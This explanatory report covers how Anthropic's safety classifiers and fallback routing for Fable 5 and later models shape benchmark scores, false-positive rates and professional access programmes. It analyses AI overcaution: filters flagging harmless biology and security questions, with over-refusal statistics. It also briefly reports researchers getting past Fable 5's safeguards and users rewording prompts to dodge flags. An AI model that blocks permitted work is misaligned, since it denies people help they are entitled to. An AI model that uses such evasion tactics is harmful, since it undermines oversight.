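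On APEX-Agents, which tests legal, banking and consulting work, the new classifier made no measurable difference. Mercor reports that Fable 5 solved 246 of 480 tasks before the change and 243 after it, with pass rates of 43.6% and 43.3%. In June, Mercor had published a pass rate of 45.0% for the original model, so its two figures for that model differ by 1.4 percentage points, more than the 0.3-point drop after the change.

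### Tasks, tokens and index versions

Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a score of 66 for Fable 5.1, with fallback models producing about 4% of the output tokens. Its June figure of 8% was a share of tasks, so the two figures do not show that fallback halved.

Suppose 100 tasks consist of eight science questions that take 10,000 tokens each and 92 agent tasks that take 50,000 each. If a fallback model answers all the science questions, it handles 8% of the tasks but writes 1.7% of the tokens. If it instead takes over one agent task that runs to 200,000 tokens, it handles 1% of the tasks and writes about 4% of the tokens.

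The fallback model's share of tasks and its share of tokens differ even more when the switch happens partway through a task. LatchBio, which tested Fable 5.1 on biological data analysis, found that on most of its benchmarks the majority of refusals came after the model had started work. In the median case, the model had already written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. Counting by task would attribute the whole task to the fallback model, while counting by token would credit the early work to Fable 5.1.

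Kilo, a company that makes coding tools, found that Opus produced 861 of the 5,408 steps in its Fable test, or about 16%. Opus did every step in 53 sessions, one of which had 31 steps. Kilo cautions that its tasks lean towards debugging and code review, which tend to trigger the filter.

Comparing index scores from different months can also mislead. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 in June and 62 in September, but the index had changed in between and included a newer version of Terminal-Bench. Fable 5.1 scored 66, which is only about 1 point above Fable 5's June score but 4 points above its score on the same version of the index. Fable 5's score on Vals AI's index fell further, from about 75% at launch to 66.5% now. Comparing the launch figure with Fable 5.1's 67.9% would make the newer model look about 7 points worse.

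Artificial Analysis's score for Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 53.3% to 55.5% over the summer. Anthropic's narrower biology filter might have caused the increase by letting Fable 5 answer more questions itself. A change in the test or ordinary variation could also explain it.

Evaluators have published less about fallback with Opus 5.5, which Anthropic lists among the models whose classifiers can decline a request. The model has a pass rate of 43.4% on the 122 tasks in version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam, and Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* reports 38.2% on the archived set of 147. The difference doesn't show progress, because both scores are for the same model on different sets of tasks. Neither leaderboard has a column for fallback, although 31 of the 122 newer tasks concern health or the life sciences.

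In Snorkel AI's summaries of other benchmarks, Opus 5.5 leads Fable 5.1 by 1.4 points on a test of library design and by 4.6 on senior-level software engineering, but by 23.3 on Terminal-Bench-Science, which uses researchers' own workflows. Fable 5.1's filter could easily have caused much of the 23.3-point gap through fallback or blocking, but so could a real difference in scientific skill, and there are no fallback counts to help tell which.

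### Which score should rank a model?

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* distinguishes "pure" evaluations, which try to measure Fable 5 alone, from "practical" ones, which include refusals and fallbacks. A blended score is practical. When the filter fires, most people who use Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps get an answer from Opus 4.8, so a score that ignores that answer understates the performance they get.

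The objection is that Fable 5 then gets leaderboard credit for another model's work. If the filter flagged everything, Fable 5 would score the same as Opus 4.8 without having answered any questions. The blended score also assumes a setting that API users have to request, and it rises when Anthropic chooses a better fallback model, even if Fable 5 hasn't changed.

A zero-credit score gives Fable 5 no credit for another model's answers, and it matches what a program receives through the API by default. It also penalises a filter that blocks too much, which a blended score barely does if the fallback model is good. But it can be a very misleading measure of knowledge, since ranking 94th on GPQA doesn't mean that 93 other models have more scientific knowledge than Fable 5.

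Scores that count only the tasks a model answered come closest to measuring the model itself, provided that rival models are compared on the same tasks, as in Agents' Last Exam. But even a fair comparison is of little use to someone whose work consists mostly of the kinds of tasks left out.

The blended score seems the best default for a general leaderboard, with the flagged share and the zero-credit score reported next to it, because developers can get the blended result by changing one setting, whereas nobody outside Anthropic's vetted programmes can get the unfiltered model. A laboratory that can't use fallback should use the zero-credit score for its own subject. Evaluators who have kept their logs can calculate that score without rerunning anything, so they have little reason to omit it.

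Whichever rule evaluators use, they should also date each result and repeat the test after a major change to the classifiers, as Mercor did.

### What evaluators now record

Evaluators do not yet share a standard for reporting fallback use. Vals AI again published both scores for Fable 5.1, along with the number of tasks that used fallback. Artificial Analysis states which fallback setting it used and how much work the fallback did, but it switched from counting tasks to counting tokens, which makes its figures hard to compare over time.

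ARC Prize has adopted a similar practice for a different problem. On ARC-AGI-3, it may test a model both with a minimal harness that works the same way for every company and with one that uses the developer's own tools for managing long conversations. Its policy is to report and label these results separately because they measure different things. The policy has no equivalent rule for fallback, but the same approach would work.

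Inspect automatically counts the fallbacks in each task, so evaluators can filter the results afterwards. Without a fallback, a blocked task normally scores zero and looks like a genuine failure. Evaluators can avoid this by using a setting that treats refusals as errors, but by default the first such error stops the whole evaluation.

That setting can also apply to the model that grades the answers. A grader's own safety classifier may block a correct answer about virology, and the model under test could then lose credit for it. Inspect lets evaluators set separate rules for the grader and the model under test.

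## How much harmless work do filters interrupt in everyday use?

Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5 that less than 5% of sessions involved a fallback to Opus 4.8. For most people, this was probably a minor nuisance. But the figure is an average across all users, so it shows little about how often the filter interrupted a biologist or a security engineer. It also includes flags on both harmful and harmless requests.

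### What the 5% figure leaves out

In an invented example, 4% of sessions involve biology, and the filter interrupts 80% of those and 1.9% of all others. The overall rate is about 5%, but the filter would interrupt a programmer in about one session in 53 and a biologist in four out of five. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* raises the same problem for security teams, whose sessions are far from typical.

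Anthropic's estimate for one safeguard suggests that some organisations can be affected far more than others. In the system card, which thezvi quotes, Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard against frontier AI development to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would affect about 30% of their requests. AI developers probably use Claude much more than the average customer, so the true share may be lower. If they sent ten times as much traffic as average, the safeguard would still affect about 3% of their requests, a hundred times the overall rate.

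A flag in a session may be correct, for example if someone asked for help with malware. Anti-Abuse points out that the 5% figure combines correct blocks with unintended ones, so it sets an upper limit on how common false positives could have been but doesn't measure them.

As in biology, the filter also blocks some harmless cybersecurity work on purpose. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a list that sorts cybersecurity work into four categories:

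- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the filter should always block.
- High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), which it should also block for now.
- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, which it often allows but blocks a large fraction of the time.
- Benign use, such as debugging and log analysis, which it should allow.

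A penetration tester working under contract is doing harmless work, but by this list, blocking them is correct. Even if Anthropic eliminated every block it considers a mistake, the tester still couldn't use the model for their job.

### How flag rates grow with use

A low flag rate per exchange can become a noticeable rate per session. Anthropic's January 2026 classifier system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. If flags were independent, the probability that a session of n exchanges contained at least one would be:

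1 − (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ

| Exchanges in the session | Chance of at least one flag |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 39% |

The 4.9% for 100 exchanges is close to Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 only by coincidence. The January system covered far fewer subjects, and most sessions are presumably much shorter than 100 exchanges. If the average Fable 5 session had ten exchanges, flagging 5% of sessions would mean flagging about 0.5% of exchanges, ten times the January rate.

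Flags cluster in real use because someone who asks one question about viruses will probably ask another, and the first question stays in the conversation. At a rate of 0.05%, 1,000 sessions of 100 exchanges would produce 50 flags. If they fell at random, they would interrupt about 49 sessions. If each affected session had ten flags, they would interrupt only five. Clustering therefore lowers the share of sessions with a flag, but people in those five sessions would have a tenth of their exchanges interrupted.

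Fallback makes the count even harder to interpret because, with sticky routing, a session with one recorded flag may have lost either a single answer or an hour of Fable 5's work.

### How many flags are correct?

As with self-assessment, most of a filter's flags may be mistakes, because harmful requests are so rare. Suppose that one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and that the filter catches 90% of harmful exchanges and flags 0.05% of harmless ones. In 100,000 exchanges, it would make an average of 0.9 correct flags and 50 mistaken ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be:

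0.9 / (0.9 + 50) ≈ 1.8%

The harmful share is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Harmful exchanges per 100,000 | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 50 | 64% |

When harm is this rare, catching more of it barely improves precision. In the first row, a filter that caught every harmful exchange would still have a precision of only 2%. Cutting the false positive rate by 90% would raise precision to 15%.

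A filter with low precision may still be worth using. In the first row, about 50 harmless exchanges in 100,000 would get a weaker model's answer or none. That might be acceptable if the filter stopped one serious attempt to make a weapon, but it wouldn't be if the attacker could easily find the same information elsewhere.

### What users reported

In Fable 5's first week, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, one of many reported mistakes. More complaints followed when the model returned in July. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) describes screenshots of flags on questions about metamorphosis, mitochondria and the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. The headline's "Refuses" is too strong for at least one of these cases, since the person who asked about mitochondria got a basic answer, along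 with a notice that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now".

The cancer question came from Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist. He had already complained in June that standard oncology terms alone triggered the filter, according to the Italian technology site IlSoftware. Some observers suspected that the system was also considering users' profiles and earlier conversations. This is plausible, because Fable 5's classifiers check both the current message and the app's stored memory, which for an immunologist might well contain a lot of biology.

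Box cites a researcher at SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, whose ordinary defensive work was flagged and sent to Opus 4.8. The work included incident response, detection engineering and basic forensics. Anthropic classes incident response as benign in its July list, so at least some of these flags were mistakes by its own standard.

The reports from AI safety researchers are less reliable. thezvi quotes one user who said Fable 5 would help with interpretability research, the study of how models work internally, as long as he kept mentioning safety and never wrote "improve". Another had removed all references to red-teaming and adversaries. thezvi presumes these users were mostly joking or guessing. He triggered the classifiers himself only when asking about Fable 5's system card, a document that discusses hacking and biological weapons at length.

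These anecdotes are good evidence that the filter made particular mistakes, but they can't show how often it makes mistakes. People post the absurd cases and have no reason to post a normal answer about mitochondria. The same question may also get a different result the next day, as the one about protein did.

Outside testers have measured fallback rates, but mostly on benchmarks and test tasks that don't represent ordinary work. There doesn't seem to be a systematic study of Fable 5's false positives by profession. Researchers could do one without Anthropic's help by asking a few hundred nurses, biologists and security analysts to record a week of requests, then having experts judge the flagged ones. Without such a study, nobody outside Anthropic can say whether a typical nurse triggered the filter every day or once a month.

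### Was the launch filter too broad?

Anthropic said that a narrower filter would have caused a delay, and that harmless and dangerous biology can look similar. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier could easily flag a project like that as an attempt to make a poison, or let through a real attempt as drug research.

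A broad filter also makes jailbreaks less useful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour. With a wide safety margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the filter reaches only requests that are probably harmless. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch.

thezvi defended the decision by comparing Fable 5 with the realistic alternative, which was to use Opus 4.8 for everything. Someone who gets Opus 5% of the time is better off than someone who gets it 100% of the time. A biologist got little from the launch except interruptions, but could still choose Opus 4.8 directly and be no worse off than before.

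Programmers had a better complaint about the classifier Anthropic added in July. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

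Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that several, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. So programmers lost some of Fable 5's help to a classifier that blocked something an attacker could get from another model. But the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the new classifier may have been part of what it took to make the model available again.

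The interruptions may also have cost Anthropic business. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

### Did retuning the classifiers help?

The August update to the biology classifier should have helped patients, students and clinicians most, because Anthropic expected far fewer fallbacks on questions about symptoms, lab results and classroom biology. But requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and the company said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

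In August, Anthropic reported an 85% reduction in all biology-related fallbacks in its testing, but in September it applied the figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The reductions for these two groups can differ. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 biology fallbacks concern everyday questions and the other 100 concern professional research. If an update removes 85% of the everyday fallbacks and none of the others, 235 remain, so the overall reduction is 76.5%.

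The 60% reduction in cybersecurity interventions that came with Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret. The same announcement describes it once as 60% fewer false positives and once as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, which would include correct flags. Anthropic also changed the rules, so Fable 5.1 is now allowed to search for software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Allowing this work reduces interruptions for people checking their own code, even if the classifier is no better at telling attackers from defenders.

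Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with the "previous safeguards on Fable 5", which presumably included the stricter July classifier. If that classifier had, hypothetically, doubled the intervention rate, a 60% reduction would leave it at 80% of the June level. Fable 5 lost about 10 points when Mercor repeated its test after the July change, which suggests that interventions increased substantially for at least some kinds of work. Vals AI still recorded fallbacks on 74.4% of SRE Bench tasks with Fable 5.1.

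The company reported about 55% fewer blocks for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1. This figure and the 60% may not measure the same thing, but if they do, only 18% of the earlier interventions remain (0.40 × 0.45). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to the filter. The gap is well within the noise, since the standard error for each model in Anthropic's Fable 5.1 tests was 3.5 to 4.5 points.

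All of these reductions are the developer's own figures, and they don't measure how much harmful content the new classifiers miss. That amount would have risen if the company had simply raised the thresholds. Anthropic says it verified that the new biology classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish a detection rate with the announcement.

### Choosing a model with a lighter filter

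Users can also avoid some interruptions by choosing a model that Anthropic considers less dangerous. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training. Cybersecurity requests to Opus 5 fall back less often than those to Fable 5, and biology questions don't fall back at all.

Opus 5 is the easy choice for most biologists because Fable 5 has sent flagged biology requests to it since August. Starting with Opus 5 gives them the same model for those requests without the switch, and they give up little on other work. At maximum effort, Opus 5 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and cost $2.03 per task, compared with 60 and $2.75 for Fable 5 with fallback. However, Opus 5 makes things up more often and recalls fewer facts, which might bother a researcher more than an occasional fallback.

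### Access for vetted professionals

Anthropic vets security professionals through its Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved users a less restrictive filter. This makes sense given base rates. If only one in a million exchanges with vetted users were harmful, about 0.2% of the exchanges flagged by the filter in the earlier example would be harmful, so keeping that filter at full strength would achieve very little.

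Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three access levels (Defense, Red Team and Specialized) that cover Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days. Independent researchers can apply only for Defense, and the US government helps review every organisation that wants Specialized access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

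Users with Defense access must also adopt phishing-resistant login checks and stop using API keys, the passwords that programs use to connect to the model, by 15 December 2026. The programme covers security work on an organisation's own systems, so a consultancy needs separate approval for each service it provides to clients. A company that wants to build the model into a security product for customers can so far only register its interest.

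Some defenders may need to apply even though their work was on Anthropic's benign list. In July, that list included reverse-engineering malware, or taking malicious software apart to see how it works. By October, Anthropic was warning that the classifiers might interrupt "malware analysis" on its generally available models, and advising professionals whose work was blocked to apply.

There is little evidence on how well the programme works. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a single case, from before Fable 5's launch, in which the filter blocked a researcher in the morning and the programme approved them within three hours. The newsletter also suggests that Anthropic favours applicants with public work, such as published vulnerability reports or conference talks, which would make approval harder for a junior analyst. Anthropic warns that approved users will still meet some refusals and classifier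 blocks on work that their access level allows. Anthropic could measure how much the programme helps by comparing flags per user before and after approval, using data it already has.

Defenders can also benefit from the stronger model without prompting it directly. In August, Anthropic made Mythos 5 available in Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests fixes for people to review. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic also promised to bring the model to partners' defence tools.

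OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber similarly applies fewer cybersecurity restrictions to users who verify their identity. Verification makes misuse easier to trace but can't rule it out, because a verified employee of a real company may still have bad intentions or lose control of their account.

Biologists have waited longer than security professionals. In June, Anthropic said that some biomedical researchers would get access "in the coming weeks" with the biology filter lifted. By 1 September, it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, in partnership with the US government, and said it expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of US organisations. By November, the programme offered Mythos 5.2, and life sciences researchers could apply through it for advanced capabilities.
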